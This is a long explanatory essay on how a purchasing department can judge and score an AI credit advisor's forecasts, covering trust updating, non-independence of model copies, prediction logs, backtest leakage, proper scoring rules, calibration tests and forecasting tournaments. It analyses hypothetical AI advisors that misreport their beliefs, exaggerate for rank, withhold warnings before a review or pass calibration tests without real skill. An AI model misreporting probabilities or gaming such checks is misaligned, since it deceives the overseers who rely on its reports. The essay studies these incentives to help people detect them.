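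Suppose an overseer starts with a 5% belief that a supplier will default and beta(2,1) trust in the advisor. If the advisor warns of a default and then withdraws the warning, local updating in Olsson's model leaves the belief at 8.7%. If the advisor first clears the supplier and then warns of a default, the belief ends at 7.1%. Global updating evaluates both reports in one network, starting from the original belief and trust. It gives 5% in either order because the reports cancel out.

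Merdes and colleagues regard global updating as the correct Bayesian procedure, but they don't think it solves the problem of learning whom to trust. The overseer's initial trust determines how much weight every report on the claim gets, and this influence doesn't fade as reports accumulate. They also doubt that people could remember every past report and recalculate each time. A department that keeps a log can do this easily, so it doesn't need to accept the order effects.

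### Should an implausible claim cost the advisor trust?

People rate sources lower after they say implausible things. Collins and colleagues had 131 people rate sources such as a nurse or a drug addict from 0 to 10, before and after imagining that the source had made a claim. Ratings rose by an average of 0.45 after expected claims, such as that drinks help a severe cough, and fell by 1.14 after unexpected ones, such as that valium helps a severe cough. A separate group rated the claims themselves, and found them more convincing when they came from a reliable source (by 1.9 points) and less convincing when they came from an unreliable one (by 0.72), as if some people took the unreliable source's word as evidence of the opposite. The scenarios were brief and imaginary, and two of the six unreliable sources were salespeople with a motive to mislead.

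There is a good argument for lowering trust in an advisor before the outcome of its bold claim is known. If unreliable sources are more likely than reliable ones to make a claim, hearing it is evidence that the source is unreliable, and an overseer who ignores this discards information. Someone who says the Earth is flat should lose credibility before anyone checks. An overseer who never lowered trust in advance would trust an advisor as much after its hundredth improbable warning as after its first, at least until the outcomes were known.

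The objection is that the baseline is the overseer's own, and the overseer hired the advisor to know more. With *a* at 50%, each warning divides the odds that the advisor is reliable by 10, and each all-clear multiplies them by 1.9. These are the same factors that applied to wrong and right answers when the department checked the advisor's reading of the filings, so the department would be penalizing an unchecked warning as harshly as a proven error. With each correct warning, an advisor that predicted every default would lose trust relative to one that cleared every supplier without reading any filings. Over hundreds of suppliers, both would still earn high trust in this model, but an advisor that faced a review after three or four reports would do better to withhold its warnings.

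The objection is strongest when the overseer knows little and the advisor has evidence of its own. It hardly applies to the claim that the Earth is flat, because the listener has overwhelming evidence against it. The department's 5% falls between these cases. It is a sound average for suppliers of this kind but doesn't reflect this supplier's accounts, so a warning based on those accounts is no reason to think that the average was wrong or that the advisor ignored it.

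Lowering trust before the outcome is known can also move two unbiased colleagues' trust in opposite directions. Suppose two buyers both trust the advisor at 80% and put *a* at 10%. One starts from the 5% baseline, while the other has noticed late deliveries and starts from 20%. The same warning lowers the first buyer's trust to 67% and raises the second's to 89%. Both now think a default is more likely, as is always the case after a single warning in Bovens and Hartmann's model. Conflicting reports can also move buyers' estimates of the default risk in opposite directions. Suppose the advisor warns of a default, a credit insurer says there will be none, and *a* is 50%. A buyer who trusts the advisor at 80% and the insurer at 30% raises the estimated risk from 5% to 20%. A buyer who trusts the advisor at 30% and the insurer at 80% lowers it from 5% to 1%.

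Von Sydow and colleagues found lasting splits of this kind in simulated networks of 50 agents that shared their opinions with one another. Agents that updated their trust moved towards the truth faster at first. But agents with fixed trust later overtook them when sources were right only 66% of the time, because some of the updating groups had settled into opposing camps that discounted each other's reports.

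### Agreement on an unlikely claim

An overseer who doubts a surprising warning can consult a second advisor. Suppose two advisors, each with trust of 80% and *a* at 50%, both say that the supplier will default. *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources* (Haenni and Hartmann, 2005) gives the formula for combining several such reports. If the advisors are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. One warning has a ratio of 9 and raises belief in a default to 32%. Two warnings have a combined ratio of 81 and raise it to 81%, and a third raises it to 97%.

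Trust in the first advisor falls from 80% to 29% when it alone has made the claim, then recovers to 72% when the second agrees and 87% when the third does. Madsen and colleagues, who compared people's judgments with Bovens and Hartmann's model, call this a u-shaped trajectory. McGrew also finds that agreement between independent witnesses can "give back" credibility that one of them has lost. This recovery is a strong reason to wait for a second opinion, if one is coming, before acting on the first fall in trust.

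When advisors agree, an odder claim can be more believable than an ordinary one, which Bovens and Hartmann call "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. Suppose the department asks two independent advisors, each with trust of only 30%, which supplier will default next. An unreliable advisor names a supplier at random.

| | One advisor names the supplier | Both advisors name it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 suppliers (baseline 25%) | 48% | 71% |
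| 100 suppliers (baseline 1%) | 31% | 95% |

The department should have more confidence in the name from the short list if it has one advisor, but in the name from the long list if two advisors give the same name, because two guessers would rarely pick the same supplier out of 100. This reversal depends on *a* falling along with the baseline. If *a* stays at 50%, a lower baseline always means a lower final belief. Philosophers have disagreed about how far the reasoning extends. Olsson criticised an earlier account of it by L. Jonathan Cohen, and Bovens, Hartmann and two co-authors defended Cohen. Olsson accepted some of their improvements to the probability model but rejected the defence.

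### Why copies of one model are not independent witnesses

All these gains depend on conditional independence. If we already knew whether the supplier would default, hearing one witness's report must not help us predict the other's. Two copies of the same AI model don't meet this condition. They have the same training and usually read the same filings, so a document that misleads one will probably mislead the other.

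Agreement between copies of a model can be much weaker evidence than agreement between independent witnesses. Suppose two copies are either both reliable or both unreliable, but still guess separately when they are unreliable. Their agreement then raises belief to 47%, compared with 81% for independent witnesses. If unreliable copies also make the same guess, the second warning adds nothing and belief stays at 32%, even with a thousand copies. Asking one model the same question many times can test its consistency, but the answers don't count as independent evidence.

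Vallinder and Olsson think it plausible that people assume sources are independent unless they have reason to think otherwise. A manager who sees three AI tools agree may therefore treat their answers as three independent pieces of evidence, when all three tools run the same model under different brand names. Even tools from different companies may depend on the same payment database.

Agreement is sometimes evidence for a claim even when people did not reach it independently. Vallinder and Olsson discuss a case in which many people believe a claim because they all defer to one expert, and they accept that the number of believers should still raise one's confidence. This may be because each person had some chance to judge the expert before deferring. Copies of a model do not judge one another this way, so the department will learn more from a source with different evidence, such as a site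 visit or a call to the supplier's bank, than from running the advisor again.

### What to do during the 90 days

The department should believe the warning, but less than the advisor does. In the three-node network, it should give the warning a 25% chance of being right, which is enough to justify the back-up order.

Overseers who doubt the advisor should check its claim. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) describes how readers turn their attention to a claim's source when the claim conflicts with what they believe. Lower trust helps if it leads them to reexamine the content or look for other evidence. Rejecting a claim only because of how it sounds is the same mistake as accepting it for that reason. The department can ask which filing the warning is based on and read it.

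The department should also record the fall in trust from 50% to 37%, but mark it as provisional. If the advisor reports 60% for another supplier in the meantime, the lower trust justifies a belief of 19% instead of 25%. The department shouldn't withdraw any of the advisor's permissions on this basis, since the simulations suggest that revising trust in this way is hardly better than leaving it unchanged.

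Once the outcome is known, the department should go back to the original 50% and update on the report and the outcome together. Competent advisors report 60% for 56% of the suppliers that default and incompetent ones for 8%, so a default raises trust to 88%. For suppliers that survive, the rates are 2% and 8%, so survival lowers trust to 20%. The provisional 37% is the average of these two results, weighted by the probabilities of default and survival, and the result for the actual outcome replaces it. If the department instead started from 37% and applied the same rates, it would count the surprise of the report twice. Trust would then reach only 80% after a default, penalizing the advisor for a surprising warning that turned out to be right.

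## Recording and scoring predictions once outcomes are known

The trust levels of 88% after a default and 20% after a survival depend on guesses about how often competent and incompetent advisors report 60%. The department can replace those guesses with counts once it has enough past forecasts, provided it recorded the right information when each forecast arrived.

### What to write down

A usable entry for the supplier warning might look like this.

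| Entry | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Date and model version | 1 March, version 4.2 | One model gets credit for another's forecasts |
| Claim | This supplier will default | "The supplier faces headwinds" is true whatever happens |
| Probability | 60% | "A serious risk" fits both outcomes |
| Deadline | 30 May | The warning stays open until it comes true |
| Resolution rule | An insolvency filing in the court register, or a debt more than 30 days overdue | People argue afterwards about what counts as a default |
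| Baseline | 5% for such suppliers, 10% from the credit insurer | The advisor gets credit for what others already knew |

The deadline matters more than it seems to, because a warning without one can easily come true by chance. If an average supplier has a 5% chance of defaulting each quarter, it has a 64% chance of defaulting within five years. An advisor that predicts a supplier's default without giving a date will therefore probably be able to claim eventually that it was right.

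Somebody other than the advisor should apply the resolution rule carefully, because a few mistakes can make a record of rare events unreliable. Suppose 100 of 2,000 suppliers default, and a clerk misrecords 2% of outcomes at random. The log will show 98 of the real defaults and 38 that never happened, so more than a quarter of the recorded defaults will be false. Automated tools also make mistakes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cites error rates of 1% to 5% for an AI search tool that resolved forecasting questions.

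The department should store the baseline on the day of the forecast, since nobody can reconstruct it fairly after the supplier has failed. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a benchmark that does this automatically. AI agents forecast questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and the system saves the market's price when forecasts close. Each agent first submits a cryptographic fingerprint of its forecasts and reveals the forecasts only after the deadline, so it can't revise them or copy a competitor's. For a department, a log that the advisor can't edit is enough.

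The department should also choose which questions the advisor answers. An advisor that chooses when to make forecasts can limit them to firms whose troubles are already in the news, and a vendor that runs ten versions of a model can show the customer whichever did best. Both practices produce a misleading record, even though every entry is accurate. To prevent this, the department should ask for a forecast on every supplier on a fixed list each quarter and treat a missing forecast as equal to the baseline.

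### Why past events make a poor test

When the vendor replaces the model, the old version's record is only partial evidence about the new one. The department could assess the new version sooner by backtesting it, which means running it on last year's suppliers, whose outcomes are already known. But information about those outcomes can leak into the test in many ways.

A model asked to predict a past event may remember what happened. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) describes a model reading a US central bank statement from 2021. If its training text includes commentary from 2022, it doesn't have to infer from the statement that inflation is about to rise. Testing only on events after the model's stated training cutoff helps, but developers publish those dates as guidance for users and don't guarantee them. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff was October 2023,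 when the American and Chinese presidents had met that year. It didn't identify a meeting. When a prompt told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of 15 November. The researchers acknowledge that it could have guessed the date, because newspapers had discussed the visit in October.

Later information also reaches a model through the documents it reads during the test. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls this feature leakage, as opposed to parametric leakage through the model's weights. Limiting a search engine to old pages does not reliably prevent it. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages dated before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only with the pandemic. Restated company accounts can distort tests of a credit advisor in a similar way. Enron drastically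 restated its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer show the original figures. A model that reads the restated figures will seem to have recognized the company's problems early.

Even the choice of test questions can reveal the answers. If someone in 2026 scores a model's answer to "Will this supplier default before 2030?", the correct answer must be yes, because a no could not be confirmed until 2030. Paleka and colleagues found that the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set, and at least 10% in another, could be deduced this way. They also point out that a company that closes gets less news coverage afterwards, so test questions generated from the news will seldom be about it. A department makes the same mistake if it draws its test cases from its current list of suppliers, which leaves out the ones that failed.

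The department can reduce the leakage by using only events after the model's release date, giving the model copies of filings saved at the time, and including only questions on which either answer could have been confirmed by now. Paleka and colleagues do not claim to have proved that leakage inflated any published result. But most of these leaks help the model, so a bad backtest is stronger evidence against an advisor than a good one is in its favour. The department should wait for forecasts about events that have not happened yet before promoting an advisor.

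### Two scores that reward honest probabilities

The simplest way to score a forecast is to count it as right if it was on the correct side of 50%. By this measure, an advisor that says "no default" every time is right for 95% of the department's suppliers. Another obvious measure is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a default and 0 for none. This is worse because it rewards exaggeration. An advisor that believes the risk is 60% expects a distance of 0.48 if it says 60%, but only 0.40 if it says 100%.

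The Brier score, which dates from a 1950 article on weather forecasts, squares that distance:

Brier loss = (stated probability − outcome)²

Squaring makes honesty the best policy. Let *q* be the probability that the advisor believes and *p* the one it reports. With probability *q* the supplier defaults and the loss is (1 − *p*)², and with probability 1 − *q* it survives and the loss is *p*². The expected loss is therefore

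*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *p*² − 2*pq* + *q* = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The advisor's report doesn't affect the last term, *q*(1 − *q*), which comes from the uncertainty of the event. The other term is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise, so the advisor minimizes its expected loss by reporting what it believes. This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. If the strategic advisor believes the risk is 20% but reports 60%, it doubles its expected loss from 0.16 to 0.32.

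The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and it is also proper. The table shows both losses for the supplier, using natural logarithms.

| Forecast | Brier loss, default | Brier loss, survival | Log loss, default | Log loss, survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor, 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| Baseline, 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 3.00 | 0.05 |

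The Brier and log scores differ mainly in how they treat near-certainty. The Brier loss on a yes-or-no question cannot exceed 1, but the log loss has no limit. An advisor that gives a supplier a 0% chance of defaulting takes an infinite log loss if the supplier defaults, and no later predictions can offset it. The log score therefore suits claims on which false certainty would be disastrous, but it is sensitive to errors in recording outcomes. If the clerk records 2% of outcomes wrongly, an advisor that is 99.9% sure gets the best expected score by reporting about 98%. Paleka and colleagues recommend computing both scores, along with calibration.

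An advisor that cares only about its average score will be honest under either rule, but one that also gains from causing a meeting has another incentive that neither score includes.

### Skill relative to the baseline

A Brier loss of 0.16 means little until the department compares it with the loss from using no advisor, which here means a baseline forecast of 5%. Subtracting the advisor's loss from the baseline's gives a gain of 0.7425 if the supplier defaults and −0.3575 if it survives. A single comparison is weak evidence of the advisor's accuracy, because the baseline scores better whenever the supplier survives, even if 60% was exactly the right figure. On average, the advisor's 60% forecasts score better than the baseline if the suppliers concerned default more than 32.5% of the time. That threshold is the midpoint between 5% and 60%, because the forecast closer to the true frequency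 has the lower average Brier loss.

Under the log score, the break-even point is about 26%. If 30% of the suppliers with a 60% warning default, the advisor beats the baseline on the log score but loses on the other proper score. Both results are valid, and they differ because the log score penalizes the baseline's 5% forecast more heavily for the defaults it missed. But an overseer or vendor who picks the score after seeing the results can choose the winner, so the choice of score also belongs in the prediction log before the first outcome is known.

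An honest advisor never expects to score worse than the baseline. If it assigns an outcome probability *q* and the baseline assigns *b*, its expected gain over the baseline is (*b* − *q*)², which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. It therefore has no reason to skip questions, and if an advisor asks to skip many of them, the department should ask why.

Averaging scores over different kinds of question can hide skill at predicting rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a base rate of 50% and 50 with a base rate of 5%. A forecaster that predicts every rare event perfectly but gives the base rate on the other questions has an average Brier loss of about 0.125. Another gives the base rate on the rare events but cuts its loss on the 50% questions from 0.25 to 0.15. Its average is about 0.1, which looks clearly better. A constant 5% forecast already has a loss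 of only 0.0475 on the rare events, so even perfect forecasts of supplier defaults can't lower the loss by more than that per supplier. If the same advisor also predicts whether deliveries will be late, the department should keep separate tallies for defaults and late deliveries. Weighting forecasts by importance, such as counting one about a vital part more than one about paper clips, is a separate matter.

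### Calibration and discrimination

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, compare two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One gives a 100% chance of rain before each wet day and 0% before each dry day, while the other gives 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has an average Brier loss of 0 and the second has 0.25. The losses differ because of discrimination, the ability to separate cases that will turn out differently.

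The Brier score combines the two qualities. If the department groups an advisor's forecasts by the probability stated, the average loss is

Brier loss = uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination

Uncertainty is the loss from always forecasting the overall frequency. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and its frequency. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency.

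Of the 2,000 suppliers in the original example, the advisor gives 127 a 60% chance of default, and 32 (25%) of these default. Suppose it gives the other 1,873 a 4% chance, and 68 (3.6%) default.

| Forecaster | Uncertainty | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, always 5% | 0.0475 | 0 | 0 | 0.0475 |
| Advisor as reported | 0.0475 | 0.0077 | 0.0028 | 0.0524 |
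| Advisor, with 60% read as 25% and 4% as 3.6% | 0.0475 | 0 | 0.0028 | 0.0447 |

This advisor does worse than no advisor if the department accepts its predictions as stated. But it sorts suppliers well, and it does better than the baseline once the department corrects the labels. A department that looked only at the total score would dismiss a useful source.

The table uses hindsight to correct the labels, but Foster and Hart show that an overseer can do nearly as well in real time by replacing each forecast with the frequency of the event on earlier occasions when the forecaster gave the same number. They call this "calibeating" and prove that in the long run it removes the calibration error from the Brier loss, for any sequence of outcomes and any method of forecasting. The guarantee holds even if the advisor reacts to the discount by reporting 90%, because the overseer will then replace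 90% with the frequency observed for that group. But if the advisor reports 90% for sound and failing firms alike, the correction can't restore the lost discrimination between them. It also needs many outcomes in each group, and the department gets none for 90 days.

How much harm a calibration error does depends on the decision. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) explains that any decision under uncertainty produces its own proper score, which is the loss from taking whichever action looks best given the forecast. The department's back-up orders, for instance, are worth placing whenever the risk exceeds 10%. If the department had believed the advisor, it would have placed 127 orders at $20,000 each ($2.54 million) and avoided 32 losses of $200,000 ($6.4 million). With the 5% baseline it would have placed none. Following the advisor would therefore have saved the department $3.86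 million, despite the advisor's worse Brier loss. The advisor's overconfidence would have cost nothing, because the 60% risk it forecast and the 25% rate that occurred are both above 10%. If orders were worth placing only above a 40% risk, the same overconfidence would have led the department to place 127 orders when the risk was too low to justify them.

### Passing a calibration test without knowing anything

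Checking calibration is enough to detect ordinary overconfidence. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) quotes results from Philip Tetlock's study of political and economic pundits' predictions between 1985 and 2005. The optimists gave a 65% chance to rosy outcomes that occurred 15% of the time, and the pessimists gave a 70% chance to bleak ones that occurred 12% of the time. Anyone who kept a record of the predictions and outcomes would have trusted both groups less.

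However, calibration can rank a forecaster who knows less above one who knows more. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a papal election with 100 cardinals. A forecaster that gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the rest. The second forecaster is less well calibrated, because one in five of its 10% forecasts came true, but its forecasts are clearly more informative. The Brier score, where lower is better, ranks the two correctly, with average losses of 0.0099 for the first and 0.0085 for the second.

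*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) starts with a test that only compares the average forecast with the overall frequency. An ignorant advisor can deliberately pass it by keeping a running total of its forecasts minus the outcomes. It forecasts 50% when the total is zero, 0% when it is positive, and 100% when it is negative. From the first outcome on, the total is always either +0.5 or −0.5, so after 100 forecasts the average differs from the overall frequency by only 0.005. This advisor declares every supplier safe until one defaults, then forecasts a 100% chance that the next one will default. If defaults are independent, its average Brier loss is about 0.095, twice the baseline's.

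Requiring calibration separately for each stated probability makes the test harder, but a forecaster can still pass it without being able to predict the outcomes. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats forecasting as a game against an opponent called Nature, who chooses the outcomes. Nature can defeat a forecaster that doesn't randomise, for instance by making it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. But a forecaster that randomises can be calibrated in the long run whatever Nature does. The later proof in *Calibration* first supposes that Nature announces the odds behind its choices, so the forecaster can be calibrated by reporting those odds, rounded off. The minimax theorem then implies that, when both sides may randomise, some random method of forecasting works equally well without the announcement.

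Olszewski and Sandroni extend the result beyond calibration to any test that uses only the forecasts and outcomes so far and rarely fails an advisor that reports the true probabilities. An advisor that knows the test but nothing about the subject can almost always pass, however much data the tester collects. According to Foster and Vohra, keeping the test secret doesn't solve the problem, because the advisor can prepare for a mixture of possible tests.

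There are several ways around the theorem. Tests that resist manipulation exist if the advisor must state in advance what it would forecast after every possible sequence of events. No department will get a complete set of such forecasts, but it can ask now what the advisor would say if the supplier missed its next loan payment. Stewart, an economist at the University of Toronto, shows that a tester with its own beliefs can usually tell experts from impostors if it accepts what those beliefs imply is a small risk of failing a real expert.

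Comparing forecasters is the more practical solution. In *Comparative Testing of Experts*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) prove that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a simple reputation-style test can identify which one, to any desired precision and in a fixed, finite time. An ignorant rival has difficulty matching the informed expert because it doesn't know what that expert will predict. The result requires one of the two to know the true probabilities. Foster and Vohra describe a later theorem by Olszewski and Sandroni, which shows that several forecasters who all know nothing can still pass a test meant to find an informed one. A comparison can therefore show that the advisor predicts better than the baseline, but not that its probabilities are correct.

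For a purchasing department that is enough, because an advisor that stays calibrated by always repeating the baseline gains exactly nothing over it.

### What one bold hit is worth

The comparison with the baseline also shows how strongly a single success counts as evidence of skill. Suppose that when a skilled advisor makes a bold claim like the supplier warning, the supplier defaults 60% of the time. An unskilled advisor picks suppliers no better than chance, so its claims come true 5% of the time. A default then multiplies the odds that the advisor is skilled by 60/5, or 12, and survival multiplies them by 40/95, or 0.42. The factor of 12 is larger than the factor of 3 for justified boldness over overconfidence because the overconfident advisor's suppliers defaulted 20% of the time, compared with 5% for the unskilled advisor. The log score contains the same information, since the two forecasters'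 log losses after a default differ by 2.48, the logarithm of 12.

How far a hit should raise trust still depends on how common skill is.

| Probability of skill beforehand | After a hit | After a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 4.5% |
| 1% | 11% | 0.4% |

Suppose 100 advisors each make one bold claim. If 10 of them are skilled, those 10 score about 6 hits, and the other 90 score 4 or 5 by luck. If only one is skilled, that advisor's expected hits are 0.6, compared with about 5 lucky hits from the rest. Even if none are skilled, about five will have correctly predicted a default that nobody expected, and each can truthfully cite that success to a purchasing department.

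Further hits quickly become strong evidence of skill, provided the department also counts the misses. If the probability of skill started at 1%, a second independent hit raises it to 59%. But three misses slightly more than cancel one hit, so an advisor with one success in ten claims is far less likely to be skilled than it was at the start, while one with six is almost certainly skilled.

This arithmetic assumes the department knew of the claim before the outcome. It fails if the department hears only about successes, as the following pair of advisors shows. Both report 60% each time they warn.

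| | Warnings | Hits | Total Brier gain over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful advisor | 5 | 3 | +1.5 |
| Reckless advisor | 80 | 4 | −24.2 |

The reckless advisor has more hits because it warns 16 times as often. An unskilled advisor that gives that many warnings has a 98% chance of at least one hit, compared with 99% for a skilled advisor that gives five. The claim that an advisor "once called a default that everyone else missed" therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1, and the department should ignore the claim unless it can see the advisor's other warnings.

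*Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) argues that a correct prediction of an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. The paper derives this from a formal model and reports consistent results from two laboratory experiments and the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasters. In that survey, the analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, had the worst overall record. That analyst's forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the other experts, according to an interview with Denrell (2013), *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*.

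NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that extreme outcomes are rare, so people who consider all the evidence seldom predict them. People who overreact to a single signal predict extreme outcomes more often, and so correctly predict more of them. Denrell's example is Sung Won Sohn, one of the few forecasters to foresee a rise in inflation. Sohn credited a visit to a Californian firm that couldn't make its $250 jeans fast enough. In the two periods before that success, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

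Denrell's stronger claim, that successful bold predictions don't signal competence at all, is about right for an overseer who learns of forecasters through their successes, but too strong for one with a complete log, where a hit can carry a likelihood ratio of 12. The forecasters in the survey also predicted interest rates and inflation as single figures, so a reader could not tell a hunch from a conviction. An advisor that has to attach a probability can report an unlikely but serious danger as 15%, and lose little if it doesn't happen.

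### How many forecasts are enough

Small differences in skill take a long time to detect. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov show that the gain over the baseline on one forecast has a variance of 4*q*(1 − *q*)(*b* − *p*)², where *q* is the true probability, *b* the baseline and *p* the forecast. A bolder forecast therefore reveals more about skill but also adds more noise, while one that copies the baseline reveals nothing. The number of independent forecasts needed is roughly

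*n* = 6.2 × 4*q*(1 − *q*)(*b* − *p*)² / (average gain)²

The value 6.2 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real gain and a 5% chance of reporting a gain when there is none. The formula gives these figures when the odds are even and the forecasts differ from the market by 15 percentage points.

| Average Brier gain over the market | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56 |
| 0.02 | 348 |
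| 0.01 | 1,392 |
| 0.005 | 5,567 |

Halving a forecaster's average gain quadruples the number of predictions needed to distinguish it from luck. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov simulated three forecasters that had real information about the true probabilities. After about 350 forecasts each, their average gains were between 0.003 and 0.005, and none was distinguishable from luck. The researchers advise against ranking forecasters on fewer than 140 resolved predictions.

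The department's case is easier in one respect, because an advisor that predicts 60% where the baseline is 5% can score much better than the baseline if it is right. If such suppliers default 60% of the time, the average gain is 0.30, and the formula gives a sample size of about 20 forecasts. That figure is approximate, since the formula works best with larger samples. But the competent advisor in the three-node network gives this warning about only 4.7% of suppliers, so it would have to assess about 425 suppliers to produce 20 warnings.

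All these numbers are correct only if outcomes are independent, and supplier defaults are not. A recession, or the closure of one large customer, can bring down many firms in the same quarter. If the gains on any two forecasts have a correlation of even 0.02, then 350 forecasts contain no more information than 44 independent ones. An advisor that happened to predict many defaults just before a recession would score very well on hundreds of suppliers after being right about only one event. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods. Forecasts for 80 suppliers in each of five quarters are better evidence than forecasts for 400 suppliers in one quarter.

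The department can collect outcomes faster by adding questions that resolve sooner than defaults, such as whether a supplier will deliver late next month or whether its next accounts will show a loss. However, skill at predicting late deliveries may not carry over to defaults. If the department checked the totals every quarter and stopped as soon as they looked good, it would make more false discoveries than the 5% in the formula, so repeated checks need stricter thresholds.

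## How forecasting tournaments build reputations, and what they reward

A department that would need hundreds of forecasts to judge its own advisor may prefer to rely on an existing track record. Forecasting tournaments put the same questions to many people, and now to many AI systems, then score the answers and publish a ranking. A vendor can tell the department that the advisor came third out of a thousand. How much weight the department should give that rank depends on how the organisers turned scores into ranks, and on whether entrants could improve their rank by reporting something they didn't believe.

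### How the Good Judgment Project picked its top 2%

The best-known forecasting reputations come from the Good Judgment Project, one of five teams in the geopolitical tournaments that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. The project called the top 2% of its forecasters superforecasters. As Atanasov and Himmelstein explain in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023), it chose them only by their rank at the end of a season, which lasted about nine months and had more than 100 questions.

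Participants could revise a forecast while the question stayed open, so their score on a question is the average of their daily Brier losses. Some questions are much harder than others, and participants chose which to answer. To adjust for difficulty, researchers usually take a forecaster's loss on a question, subtract the average loss of everyone who answered it, and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how much those losses varied. On a hard question with an average loss of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.20, a loss of 0.30 is one standard deviation better than average. On an easy question where both figures are 0.02, a loss of 0.04 is one standard deviation worse than average. The forecaster's standing is the average of these adjusted scores.

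Past rank predicted later accuracy fairly well. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, forecasters' accuracy in one year correlated at 0.65 with their accuracy in the next, and roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status. With that correlation, someone who was two standard deviations better than average one year should be about 1.3 better the next, losing about a third of the lead.

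*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that superforecasters as a group stayed highly accurate for two years running, even though their accuracy should have regressed toward the mean. But the project had also put them into elite teams, and *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, cites the project's trials as evidence that teams beat individuals. Some of the later accuracy may therefore have come from working in teams.

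### Points, coverage and percentiles

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, ranks its entrants by peer scores. A forecaster's peer score on a question is the average log loss of the other entrants minus the forecaster's own, multiplied by 100. Suppose the purchasing department's advisor gives a supplier a 60% chance of default, and two rivals say 10% and 5%. The advisor scores +214 if the supplier defaults and −84 if it doesn't. A score of zero means the forecaster did as well as the other entrants on average, so the same forecasts earn more points against weaker forecasters. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) point out in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that a forecaster could raise their relative score by making bad forecasts from puppet accounts.

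Organisers must also decide how to treat questions that entrants skip. In its spring 2026 tournament for AI bots, Metaculus ranked entrants by the sum of their peer scores, because a bot can get a high average by being lucky on a few questions. One bot that answered only 51 of the 297 questions came 41st, though its average would have put it in the top five.

When a tournament ranks forecasters by total score, rank depends partly on how many questions they answered, so percentiles can mislead. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a bot that came 33rd in a Metaculus tournament with 1,130 human entrants, which put it in the top 3%. Only 54 of those people had answered more than three quarters of the questions, and among them 33rd place was the top 61%.

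Each way of combining scores encourages a different bad habit. Ranking by average Brier loss rewards skipping hard questions. Sempere and Lawsen prove that a forecaster whose average loss is 0.09 should skip every question with a probability between 10% and 90%, even when they know the probability exactly, because the expected loss on such a question is above 0.09.

Ranking by the sum of relative scores rewards copying. Suppose two forecasters say 10% and 50%, and a third, who knows nothing about the question, reports their average, 30%. If the event happens, the third forecaster's Brier loss is 0.49 and the others average 0.53. If it doesn't, the losses are 0.09 and 0.13, so the copier gains 0.04 either way. One of the two researchers, then among the top 50 on Metaculus, thought a newcomer could reach the top 100 within a few months by copying the community's forecast on every question.

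Peer scores don't remove this advantage, because the copier in the example would still earn 29 or 4 points. Metaculus partly addresses this by hiding its professional forecasters' answers from the bots.

### When only first place pays

Even under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster who cares only about coming first can gain by exaggerating. Suppose ten equally good advisors compete for one contract, which will go to whichever has the lowest Brier loss on a single supplier. All ten have read the same filings and believe the risk of default is 20%. If they all report 20%, they tie, and a random draw gives each a 10% chance of winning. If one reports 60% instead, it wins whenever the supplier defaults, so its chance of winning doubles to 20%, even though its expected loss also doubles.

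An advisor would do even better by reporting 10%, because it would win whenever the supplier survives, but only until its rivals did the same. The reports become stable when eight advisors say 0% and two say 100%, even though all ten believe the risk is 20%. The eight then share the 80% chance that the supplier survives, and the two share the 20% chance that it defaults, so each advisor again has a 10% chance of winning. Any advisor that changed its report would lower its chance.

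Advisors can have an incentive to exaggerate even when their beliefs differ. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes two forecasters, one who thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening and one who thinks it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she instead reports anything above 90%, she wins if it does happen, which she thinks is 80% likely.

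Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) had already analysed a game between two forecasters who each want both a good score and a bonus for beating the other. According to Witkowski and colleagues' summary of the result, forecasters who care about their rank typically report more extreme probabilities than they believe. Forecasters can therefore have a reason to exaggerate even when they are also rewarded for their score.

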